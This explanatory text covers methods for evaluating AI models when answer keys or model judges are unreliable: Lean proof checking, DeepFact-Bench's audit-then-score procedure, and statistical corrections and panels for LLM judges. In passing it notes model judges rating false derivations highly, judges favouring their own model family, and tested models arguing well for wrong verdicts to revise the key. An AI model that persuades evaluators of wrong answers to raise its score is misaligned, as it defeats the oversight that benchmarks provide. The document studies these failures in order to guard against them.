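A model can sometimes do without critics and judges by writing its proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for economic theory, recommends this kind of check because a model cannot pass it by getting others to agree. The paper cites research in which model judges gave near-perfect scores to false derivations. For the invented question about primes, Lean could confirm the answer 7 and would not accept B's false lemma or D's claim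 that 2047 is divisible by 3.

Marro and colleagues consider formal proof valuable, but they note that many tasks are hard or impossible to formalise, that the formal statement may not match what the questioner meant, and that formal proofs take a lot of work. Sun adds that such proofs depend on libraries of formalised mathematics, which people have to build and maintain.

Epoch AI warned of possible errors in its formal statements of the Erdős problems, and such errors are easy to make. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a statement that looks right may mean something else.

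The objection about work is less convincing when AI writes the formal proof. The kernel checks a proof in the same way whoever wrote it and however long it is, so people need to check only the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter. This answers Marro and colleagues' concern that people would have to find a way to verify the AI's proof, which may be too long to read. The effort of writing formal proofs is still a limit, but Marro and colleagues note that AI systems are improving rapidly at this.

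Some tasks still have no adequate formal statement. When GPT-3.5 voted against its own explanation, the question had asked for both a proof and an account of why the result matters, and the disputed mistake was in that account. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract, whose meaning depends on how people interpret it.

A benchmark could combine the two approaches. When a witness is a calculation or a failing test case, a program can run it and settle the objection without a vote. The judges and people would then deal only with objections about meaning, ambiguity or missing explanation.

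## DeepFact-Bench: the answer key is revised by the models it tests

Experts who write an answer key can be wrong about their own field. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists check claims from AI-written research reports, and mixed in some claims whose correct verdicts the researchers already knew. The specialists were right about only 60.8% of these. Because keys can be unreliable, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking uses no answer key, while DeepFact-Bench, a benchmark for automatic fact-checkers, keeps its key but lets the tested models dispute it.

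### What 60.8% measures

The specialists were doctoral students with at least one first-author publication in the field. Each student proposed six research questions. AI systems wrote reports on them, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The student then judged whether the published literature supported each sampled sentence, contradicted it or was inconclusive.

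One wrong detail is enough to fail a sentence. For example, one sentence correctly named three question sets used to test a research system, but called all three "multi-hop", meaning that each question takes several steps to answer. One of the sets is not multi-hop, so the human verdict was "contradicted".

The test set has 621 claims, 143 of them hidden. Huang and colleagues made 120 of the hidden claims by planting an error in a sentence from a report. For example, one sentence listed persistence among several factors linked to language learners' listening scores, and the altered version called it the primary factor and added that motivation and age had little influence. The other 23 were narrow claims with a citation, and a model and then a person checked each one against the cited source. When the specialists later saw how the researchers had made the hidden claims, they agreed with 99.3%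 of the known verdicts, so faulty verdicts do not explain the low score.

Planting errors takes little work, because the researchers only have to confirm that their change made the sentence wrong. But it leaves about 84% of the hidden claims unsupported, compared with 27% of the claims without a planted error. Someone who rejected every hidden claim without reading it would have scored about 84%, far above the specialists' 60.8%. The specialists' score therefore mainly measures how often they noticed planted errors.

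Their accuracy on ordinary claims could be quite different. If they accepted 90% of the supported claims, they must have caught about 55% of the planted errors to score 60.8% overall. At those rates, they would judge about 81% of ordinary claims correctly. If they accepted only half of the supported claims, that figure would be about 54%. Even at 81%, about one verdict in five would be wrong, which is too many for comparing good fact-checkers.

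A hard claim can take hours to check. The project took over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims (the test set and 323 others), or roughly 25 minutes per claim across all rounds of checking. In a pilot, checkers lost focus over long sessions, and those working slightly outside their specialism were slower and less accurate. A second checker helped less than expected, because they often deferred to the first. Huang and colleagues therefore relied on one specialist per report instead of a vote.

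### Disputes come before scores

The key records a verdict on each claim and the reasons for it. A fact-checking model gives its own verdicts and submits evidence wherever it disagrees with the key. An auditor, who may be a person or another model, compares that evidence with the recorded reasons. If the auditor finds the model's case stronger, the model's verdict and reasons replace the old ones. The model receives a score only after the accepted changes have been made into a new version of the key. Huang and colleagues call this procedure audit-then-score.

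In one report, an AI system wrote that the PILLAR trial had found in 2024 that 75% of US participants preferred injections to daily pills for preventing HIV. A human specialist judged this "contradicted" because the trial would not finish until December 2025 and the cited press release did not mention it. The first reason is weak, because an unfinished trial can publish interim results.

Suppose a new model finds interim results from 2024 that support the claim. It answers "supported" and submits them as evidence, and the auditor accepts the change. The next version of the key marks the claim as supported, and the new model gets the point. Any earlier model that answered "contradicted" loses a point if someone rescores it on the new version.

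A dispute can only help the model that raises it. Only disputed claims can change, and every accepted change adopts that model's verdict. If the model agrees with the old key on a share *a* of the claims and wins a share *w* of its disputes, then

score = a + (1 − a) · w

A model that agrees with the key on 75% of claims, disputes the rest and wins 40% of those disputes scores 85%. Lost disputes don't lower its score, because those claims already counted as wrong. The auditor is therefore the only protection against a model that argues well for wrong verdicts.

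### Three rounds of audits

Huang and colleagues tried the procedure by having the specialists audit their own earlier verdicts. SmolAgents, a general-purpose search agent, raised the disputes in the first of three audits. DeepFact-Eval, a fact-checker that Huang and colleagues built, raised them in the other two. It reads the whole report, searches for relevant documents, summarises them and asks follow-up questions about details before giving a verdict with reasons.

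| Round | Model disputing the key | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial key | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audits together took about half as much expert time as writing the initial key. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the developers' own account of the project, suggests that auditing worked better because a specialist starting from scratch has to find and interpret the evidence alone, while an auditor compares two finished cases.

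Huang and colleagues also published a breakdown of what happened to each hidden claim, and its totals match the first audit. SmolAgents was right and the specialist wrong on 40 claims, and the specialist adopted the correction on 32 of them (22.4% of all hidden claims). On 23 claims the specialist was right and SmolAgents wrong, and the specialist switched to the wrong answer on four of them (2.8%). If the specialists had always followed SmolAgents, they would have scored 72.7%, so their 80.4% also reflects their own judgement.

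The specialists saw the same claims in every round, and no comparison group rechecked them without a model's help. Some of the improvement might therefore come from rechecking alone. The breakdown gives some evidence against a large effect, since the specialists corrected none of their verdicts on the 16 claims that both they and SmolAgents got wrong. But they had little reason to reconsider a verdict that matched the model's.

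Auditing only some of the disputes slowed the improvement. Huang and colleagues replayed the process, auditing a random share of the disputes in each round and ignoring the rest. Accuracy rose from 66.4% after the first round to 76.2% after the third when they audited a quarter of the disputes, and from 73.4% to 89.5% when they audited three-quarters. The 89.5% is just two hidden claims short of the result from auditing everything, so a benchmark with a small budget could skip some audits. Requiring a model auditor to agree with the specialist before any change made a difference of only a few claims in either direction.

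### Models as auditors

Specialists are expensive, so Huang and colleagues tested whether models could replace them. SmolAgents and the two versions of DeepFact-Eval each judged the hidden claims alone, then audited the verdicts of the other two. In every pairing, the verdicts were more accurate after the audit than before it.

That is a low standard when the auditor is the stronger model, because the auditor could meet it by keeping its own verdicts. The result for the two versions of DeepFact-Eval is more convincing. The combined verdicts beat both versions working alone, whichever version acted as auditor, and it made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker model did the auditing. Huang and colleagues infer that the models are limited by the evidence they find, not by their skill in comparing it.

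All of this evidence comes from hidden claims, most of which contain a definite planted error. A model may find it harder to settle a dispute over conflicting studies. The three models are also closely related: two use GPT-4.1 and two share the DeepFact-Eval design. Even so, Huang and colleagues plan to use mainly model auditors, with specialists checking periodically.

### The top scorer helped revise the key

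On the released key, DeepFact-Eval scores 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The best rival, GPT-Researcher, scores 69.1%, and SmolAgents scores 68.8%. Four older fact-checkers, which match claims to short passages from search results, score between 52.5% and 58.5%. About 59% of the test claims are supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would score slightly higher than all four.

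Two of the three audits used DeepFact-Eval's disagreements with the answer key, so some of the verdicts it is scored against were originally its own. This may have raised its score considerably. In the last audit, 182 of the 621 claims needed expert work. If those were the claims that the GPT-5 version disputed, it agreed with the key on about 71% of claims before the audit, compared with 87.2% on the released key. Part of the difference comes from scoring that merges "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one verdict. Much of the rest probably comes from verdicts that the audit changed to match its own.

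The rise in accuracy on the hidden claims suggests that most of the corrections were right, and if they were, winning disputes is not evidence of favouritism. The more serious problem is that the rivals, GPT-Researcher and the older fact-checkers, had no chance to dispute the key because none of them had beaten DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims.

GPT-Researcher would have to win between about a quarter and a half of its disputes to match the GPT-4.1 version of DeepFact-Eval, depending on how often a successful dispute also took a point from DeepFact-Eval. It seems unlikely to win that many. GPT-Researcher accepts almost every supported claim, but a third of the claims it accepts are unsupported according to the key, so nearly all its disputes would be over claims the key marks as unsupported. DeepFact-Eval's lead is probably real, but its size is less certain. A round of disputes from the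 rivals would have tested the lead directly.

The hidden claims give more independent support for the ranking, because the known verdicts on those claims did not depend on the models' disputes. However, the same researchers planted the errors and designed DeepFact-Eval. Taking part in an audit does not guarantee a high score, since SmolAgents also raised disputes and scored far lower.

### Errors that nobody disputes

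An audit starts only when a model disagrees with the key, so an error that both make goes unexamined. The clearest example is the 16 hidden claims that SmolAgents and the specialists both got wrong. A later model can dispute the key on these claims only if it does not make the same mistake, and DeepFact-Eval's first version used the same underlying model as SmolAgents.

SmolAgents also influenced which claims entered the benchmark. A report can contain hundreds of claims, so Huang and colleagues sampled the more important ones and those that SmolAgents had marked as unsupported. False claims that SmolAgents did not flag were therefore less likely to be included.

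The same problem affects estimates of a fact-checker's accuracy on other benchmarks. On SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels in 29 of 188 cases, for an accuracy of 84.6%. Huang and colleagues audited those 29 cases and raised their estimate to 94.7%, partly by extrapolating from ten cases, four of which experts decided in the model's favour. Nobody audited the 159 cases in which the model and the label agreed, so the audit could raise the model's score but not lower it.

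A random check of undisputed items would show how common shared errors are. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, did this for 1,400 tasks on which two rounds of review by language models had agreed. People reviewed 90 of them without seeing the models' labels or reports, and changed two labels. Both errors were in a group of 149 tasks that the researchers had deliberately sampled more heavily. After adjusting for this, they estimated that about 12 of the 1,400 labels (0.85%) were wrong. An estimate based on two errors is very rough, and shared errors may be more common when checking a claim takes hours.

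DeepFact-Bench has had a partial check of this kind. About a month after the audits, the specialists judged the ordinary claims again and gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time. But they could see all the models' verdicts and reasons, so this agreement shows their judgements were repeatable but doesn't show they were correct.

### What the safeguards can catch

Huang and colleagues warn that repeated revisions could gradually fit the key to the tendencies of the models that dispute and audit it. To guard against this drift, they propose monitoring accuracy on the hidden claims and periodic review by experts. They also keep version records to make the changes transparent and scores comparable.

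If model auditors began to accept bad arguments, accuracy on the hidden claims should fall. This check is less sensitive to auditors wrongly rejecting supported claims, because so few of the hidden claims are supported. If auditors came to reject 10% of supported claims by mistake, about 7% of the verdicts on ordinary claims would be wrong, but the verdicts on only two or three of the 143 hidden claims would change. Accuracy on the hidden claims might even rise, because stricter auditors could catch more of the planted errors. More true claims in the hidden set would help, as would new claims, since the specialists have now seen the current ones.

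The hidden claims also determine which models can dispute the key. To save money, Huang and colleagues plan to hold an audit only when a new model does better on these claims than the current key. A weaker model may be unusually accurate in one field and find real errors there, but this rule would keep it from disputing them.

Version records let other people look for errors, though they do not detect errors themselves. Each release lists the accepted changes and gives the reasons for each claim's verdict. A reader could pick out the verdicts that changed after DeepFact-Eval disputed them and have an independent expert check a sample.

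Experts will review the key again once changes have affected more than 5% of its verdicts, or about 31 of the test claims. This review should catch a gradual drift in which each change looks harmless. It may miss a change in the ranking, because two good models can differ by less than five points. If the experts look only at the changed verdicts, they will also miss every error that nobody has disputed.

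### Comparing scores from different versions

When 5% of the verdicts change, a model's score can rise or fall by up to five points without any change in its answers, and the gap between two models can change by up to ten points. Suppose an old model scores 80% and a new one 82% on a key with 1,000 claims. The new model successfully disputes 50 verdicts and rises to 87%. If the old model's answers matched 40 of those 50 original verdicts and match the revised verdicts on the other ten, it loses 40 matches, gains ten and falls to 77%, so the gap grows from two points to ten.

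Huang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the key's version with every score. To compare models over time, researchers should use one frozen version or rescore older models' stored answers. Rescoring takes little work here because the claims do not change.

Even rescoring can be unfair if the evidence has changed. SciFact contains the claim that ADHD drugs do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study found no increase, but newer studies with longer follow-up, including one from 2024, report a modestly higher risk of cardiovascular disease. If a benchmark revises its verdict to match, a model that answered correctly from the evidence available in 2012 now counts as wrong. A changelog would need to separate corrected mistakes from updates based on new evidence.

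### How ordinary corrections differ

Fixed benchmarks also have their keys corrected, often with help from models. Epoch AI's large revision of FrontierMath began with an AI-assisted review. A smaller correction in January 2026, described on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page, shows how a maintainer can keep scores comparable. Two of the 48 private problems were faulty. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers. The other had a faulty problem statement, which made the old answers useless, so Epoch AI reran every model that had scored over 10%. It then raised the version number and updated the scores, and no model gained a point by arguing for its own answer.

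Models can also flag errors without presenting a case to the person who decides. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) corrected a test of word meanings this way. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", for example, "study" could mean the investigation or the written report. The old key gave the investigation, but the next sentence refers to "the report". A panel of models flagged 363 of 4,917 items. Three lexicographers then judged each flagged item independently, without seeing the old label or which sense a model preferred, and a sense needed two of the three votes. The lexicographers changed 211 labels, and 56 items were removed because too few of them could agree on a sense or find one that fitted. The corrected version is frozen, and later changes will go into a separate release.

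Such a review is harder to sway than an audit by one specialist who reads the model's argument, though the screen highlighted senses that earlier labels or models had marked as plausible. It also needs three qualified people for every item, which Huang and colleagues consider unrealistic for specialised research claims.

Either way, an adjudicator is needed, because models often disagree with correct keys. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key on 1,140 questions. GPT-5.4 checked 998 of those keys against authoritative sources and confirmed only 23.8% as wrong. In the word-meaning test, by contrast, the lexicographers changed 58% of the flagged labels.

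Ordinary corrections can favour models too. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that every label they changed moved towards a reading that at least one strong model preferred, which gives language models an advantage over other systems. They checked for favouritism by testing models that had not been used in the flagging, including a family released afterwards. The GPT-5.5 models, whose output determined what was flagged, did not come first on the contested items. DeepFact-Eval, however, was used to challenge DeepFact-Bench's answer key and also came first when scored against it.

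## Correcting a model's verdicts with a small set of human labels

DeepFact-Bench uses experts to correct individual verdicts. When a benchmark only needs a model's average score, people can correct that average instead. They grade a small sample of the answers, measure how often the judge misgrades them, and adjust the score for the whole benchmark.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

As in the arithmetic for Omni-MATH, the share of answers that a judge accepts, the observed rate, depends on its sensitivity and specificity:

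observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

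Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 accepts 70% of model A's answers and 68% of model B's. A's true rate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75, or 66.7%, and B's is 64.0%. With these error rates, the raw score is too high for any model whose true rate is below 80% and too low for any model whose true rate is above 80%.

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by J also magnifies the sampling error. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

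variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − t)² · c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

Here o is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The judge grades n answers, and people label m₀ bad answers and m₁ good ones. With 1,000 graded answers and 100 human labels of each kind, model A's corrected rate has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.75 and its specificity 0.60, J would fall from 0.75 to 0.35, and the margin would be about 20 points.

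Grading more answers with the judge reduces only the first term. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the observed rate in that example is 30%, which corrects to exactly zero, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. At an observed rate of 70%, their variance formula implies that the same width requires about 540 labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

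### When two models need different corrections

The formula still works if the labelled sample has a different mix of good and bad answers from the benchmark, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. Measuring a judge once and applying the same correction to every model therefore works only if those two rates also stay the same from model to model.

But a judge may be more lenient towards some models, such as those in its own family. Suppose its specificity is 0.80 on B's answers but 0.70 on A's. A's corrected rate is then (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65, or 61.5%, which puts A behind B.

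If people label 100 bad answers from each model, the measured difference in specificity has a margin of error of about 12 points. A true difference of 10 points could therefore reverse the ranking without the measured difference being statistically significant.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. One version lets those rates vary between kinds of output, so it can handle a judge that grades some answers well and others poorly.

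### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects each model's score using human labels on that model's own answers:

1. The judge grades a large number of the model's answers.
2. People grade a small random sample of answers by the same model, and the judge grades that sample too.
3. The difference between the human average and the judge's average on the sample is an estimate of the judge's bias.
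4. Adding that difference to the judge's average on the large set gives the corrected score.

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 2,000 answers. In a separate sample of 200, it accepts 142 (71%) and people accept 132 (66%). The judge's rate in the sample is 5 points higher than the human rate, so subtracting 5 points from 70% gives a corrected score of 65%.

The method gains precision when the judge and people usually agree, because the difference between their verdicts then varies less than the human verdicts do. If they disagree on 18 of the 200 answers, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 4.6 points. The human labels alone would give 66% with a margin of 6.6 points, and it would take about 410 of them to match the corrected score's precision.

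If the judge is poor, this correction can be less precise than the human labels alone. A refined version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

corrected score = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample)

The step-by-step version corresponds to λ = 1. PPI++ uses the λ that minimises the variance, about 0.76 in this example, which gives an estimate of 65.2%. As J approaches 0, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the human average. The drawback is that each new model needs its own human labels.

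### When corrected scores can be trusted

In May 2026, Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compared these methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning. A judge read it without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key took the place of human labels. Fiedler used a random third of the questions to measure the judge's errors and the rest to compare the models.

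The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) | Biology (true lead +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Formula, error rates measured on Qwen only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, error rates measured on each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
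| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, applying Qwen's error rates to both models made a wrong result much worse, and the true value fell well outside the interval. The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Measuring each model's error rates separately removed the false confidence, but J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, so the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overstated its lead. Fiedler used a single random split, so an unlucky choice of labelled questions may have contributed to this.

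A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, so the cause may be how Gemma 3 wrote its reasoning. The judges had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the key recorded only whether the final letter was right. If a judge rejected a correct guess because its reasoning was insufficient, that would count as the judge's mistake, so the low J may partly reflect this difference.

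Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between the models, both with intervals. In biology, these figures made the risk of sharing a correction between models clear. In mathematics, the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction wrongly put Qwen ahead. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction.

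An uncorrected comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large scored Gemma at 72.3% and Qwen at 69.8%, when their true scores were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both estimates were more than double the true scores, but they were too high by nearly the same amount, so Gemma's estimated lead of 2.5 points was close to its true lead of 2.6.

Changing the judge is less of a problem than changing the model being tested, because the new judge can grade the answers that people have already labelled.

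### Judges that accept almost everything

Low specificity can keep J close to 0 even when a judge's overall accuracy is high. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece was valid. People labelled all the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

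Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Accepting everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time, so overall accuracy hid how much invalid feedback the judges missed. A sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 give a J of 0.21, so correction turns a one-point error in the observed rate into an error of almost five points. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

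To correct for this, Jain and colleagues used a regression based on the equation for the observed rate. Each of the 14 judges graded the output of all 14 models, giving 196 observed rates. The regression estimated the models' true rates and the judges' sensitivities and specificities that best fit these observed rates, using human labels for some of the models to constrain the estimates. Without labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for five models, its average error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

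Jain and colleagues call the regression twice as accurate as their best voting rule, which had a maximum error of 2.8 points. The comparison is unfair to the voting rule, because 2.8 points is its largest error across six models, while the regression's 1.2 points appears to be an average over six tests with one model each. A fairer baseline is to guess, without using a judge, that each model's true rate equals the average of the other five. That guess would be wrong by only 2.3 points on average, because five of the six models had similar rates. The regression's error is about half that. The regression assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, which Fiedler found to be false in some cases.

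### A limit on how many labels correction can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it tests, using its verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed, even if the verdicts are unlimited. A team that would have needed 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500.

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true verdicts. Across all unbiased methods of the kind they studied, each label can be worth at most

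1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the tested model's answers.

A strong model makes few mistakes, and a judge that is no more accurate than the model adds at least as many of its own. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge gives 90 correct verdicts. If the judge accepts five of the ten wrong answers and rejects five right ones, half of its rejections are mistakes. Each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is then worth only about 1.25 labels used without the judge. If the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten right ones, each label is worth 1.8.

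The proof assumes that verdicts are right-or-wrong, that people label a random sample of answers, and that the method estimates the score without bias and does not model how errors depend on the question. A judge that gives probabilities can do somewhat better, but Dorner and colleagues prove the same limit for prediction-powered inference under a similar condition. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, right-or-wrong verdicts cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

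The limit rises when judging is easier than answering. If the judge's error rate is a fraction ε of the tested model's, each human label can be worth up to 2/ε labels. Reference answers can make ε small. If GPT-4o's 98% agreement with people on Omni-MATH held for both correct and incorrect answers, each human label could be worth about 12 labels when testing a model that scores 60.5%. The limit therefore matters most when the judge has no reference answer and judging is no easier than answering.

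A weak judge's uncorrected verdicts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 100 questions have yes-or-no answers, and the judge's answers, 80 of them correct, are used as the answer key. Model X gets the same 80 right plus five that the judge got wrong, and model Y gets those 85 right plus another five. X disagrees with the judge on five questions and Y on ten, so X scores 95 and Y scores 90, even though Y answered more questions correctly.

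### Ranking models without any labels

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful result on a narrower question in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*. They ask when a judge's verdicts are enough to rank models correctly, even if the models' true scores are unknown.

When a judge marks answers right or wrong, the models' true order can be recovered if it has the same error rates for every model and is more likely to accept a good answer than a bad one. The observed rate at which it accepts a model's answers then equals J × true rate + (1 − specificity), where the true rate is the share of answers that are correct and J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Because J and specificity are the same for every model, a better model always has a higher observed rate. If a judge treats only its own answers differently, the order can still be recovered with at least two such judges and four models.

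With three or more score levels, the order can be impossible to recover even with unlimited data. Suppose a judge gives two models these scores:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 40% | 15% | 45% | 2.05 |
| Model D | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 |

If the judge is always right, C is better. But suppose it gives a 1 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2, and makes no other mistakes. Then 20% of C's answers and 80% of D's deserve a 2, so C's true average is 2.10 and D's is 2.20, which makes D better. The judge is equally strict with both models, and we can't tell from its scores alone which case is real.

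Vossler and colleagues therefore calculate rankings under different assumptions about the judge, so that the reported uncertainty includes doubt about the assumptions.

These results are consistent with Dorner and colleagues' limit, which applies to estimating each model's actual score when the judge's errors can vary from model to model. Vossler and colleagues try only to rank the models, and they mostly assume that the errors do not vary. Testing that assumption requires human labels, and Fiedler's biology results show that it can be badly wrong.

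### How much a panel of judges adds

Another proposal is to average the verdicts of several judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging reduces the error as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

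*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the most common choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

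The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two related tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But identifying the best judge requires correct labels, and Kohli chose it using the same items on which the judges were scored. The average judge scored about 67.5% on the main test, so the panel still did better, on average, than a judge chosen at random. Some pairs were ambiguous enough to divide the 100 people, and an "error" that judges shared on those pairs may be a reasonable minority reading.

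*RoPoLL* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to 13 judges that score written answers. It reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the judges' scores and concludes that panels level off at about 1.4 to 2 effective judges. These figures may understate what a panel adds because they are based on correlations between scores rather than errors, and accurate judges would give similar scores because they recognise the same good answers.

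How a panel combines its votes also matters. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. But the researchers needed human labels to choose that threshold, and more than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule can catch it.

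### Rotating the judges

Having a whole panel of judges grade every answer is expensive. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns the judges in rotation, so each grades an equal share of the answers. If one judge usually scores half a point above the panel's average and another usually scores half a point below it, the differences cancel in the final score.

The test used MT-Bench and five models, which also served as the judges. Each method made five judge calls per question, and its ranking was compared with a reference ranking based on every judge's scores for all the answers. The table shows how often each method put a different model first than the reference did.

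| Method | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | 32.8% |
| All five judges on one answer per question | 27.2% |
| Rotation over five answers per question | 20.0% |

The comparison counts only judge calls. Rotation also takes more computation to generate answers, because it needs five for each question, while the panel of five grades just one. On a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions, a single judge changed the winner 20% of the time, while all three methods with several judges kept the same winner every time.

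Rotation brings the score closer to what the full panel would give, but not necessarily closer to the true score. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that any bias shared by the whole panel remains.

### Flagging individual verdicts

A corrected average does not reveal which verdicts are wrong, and someone who wants to act on a single verdict needs to know. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, published in October 2026, estimate the risk for each verdict by a panel without using correct labels. Their method, SCUR, fits a statistical model to the judges' stated probabilities and combines three warning signs:

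- The panel as a whole does not clearly prefer either option.
- Individual judges are uncertain, or their confidence does not match what the other judges' responses predict.
- The verdict is sensitive to changes such as swapping the answers or using a stricter rubric.

Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, relative to other items in the benchmark. The risk score is

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

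so one extreme warning sign is enough to make the risk high. On one pair from Chatbot Arena, the judges unanimously chose the wrong answer. SCUR gave this verdict a risk of 0.967 because it was unusually sensitive to a change in the order of the answers.

The panel disagreed with the human choice in 34.3% of all Chatbot Arena cases and in 19.5% of the half that SCUR rated safest, compared with 22.2% for the best simpler method. On MMLU, the error rate was 23.0% overall and 6.2% in the safest half. Across five benchmarks, SCUR gave a wrong verdict a higher risk score than a correct one about 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the best simpler method on average.

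Ba and colleagues report that SCUR did better than the simpler methods when at least 80% of the judges agreed. But none of the three signs will reveal a mistake that every judge makes confidently and that persists when the order or rubric changes.

SCUR can help people decide which verdicts to review, but the verdicts it flags are not a random sample. If people label only those, the judge will look less accurate than it is, and a correction based on those labels will be wrong. A benchmark that uses both SCUR and a correction needs to draw a separate random sample for the correction or weight the labels by each answer's chance of selection.
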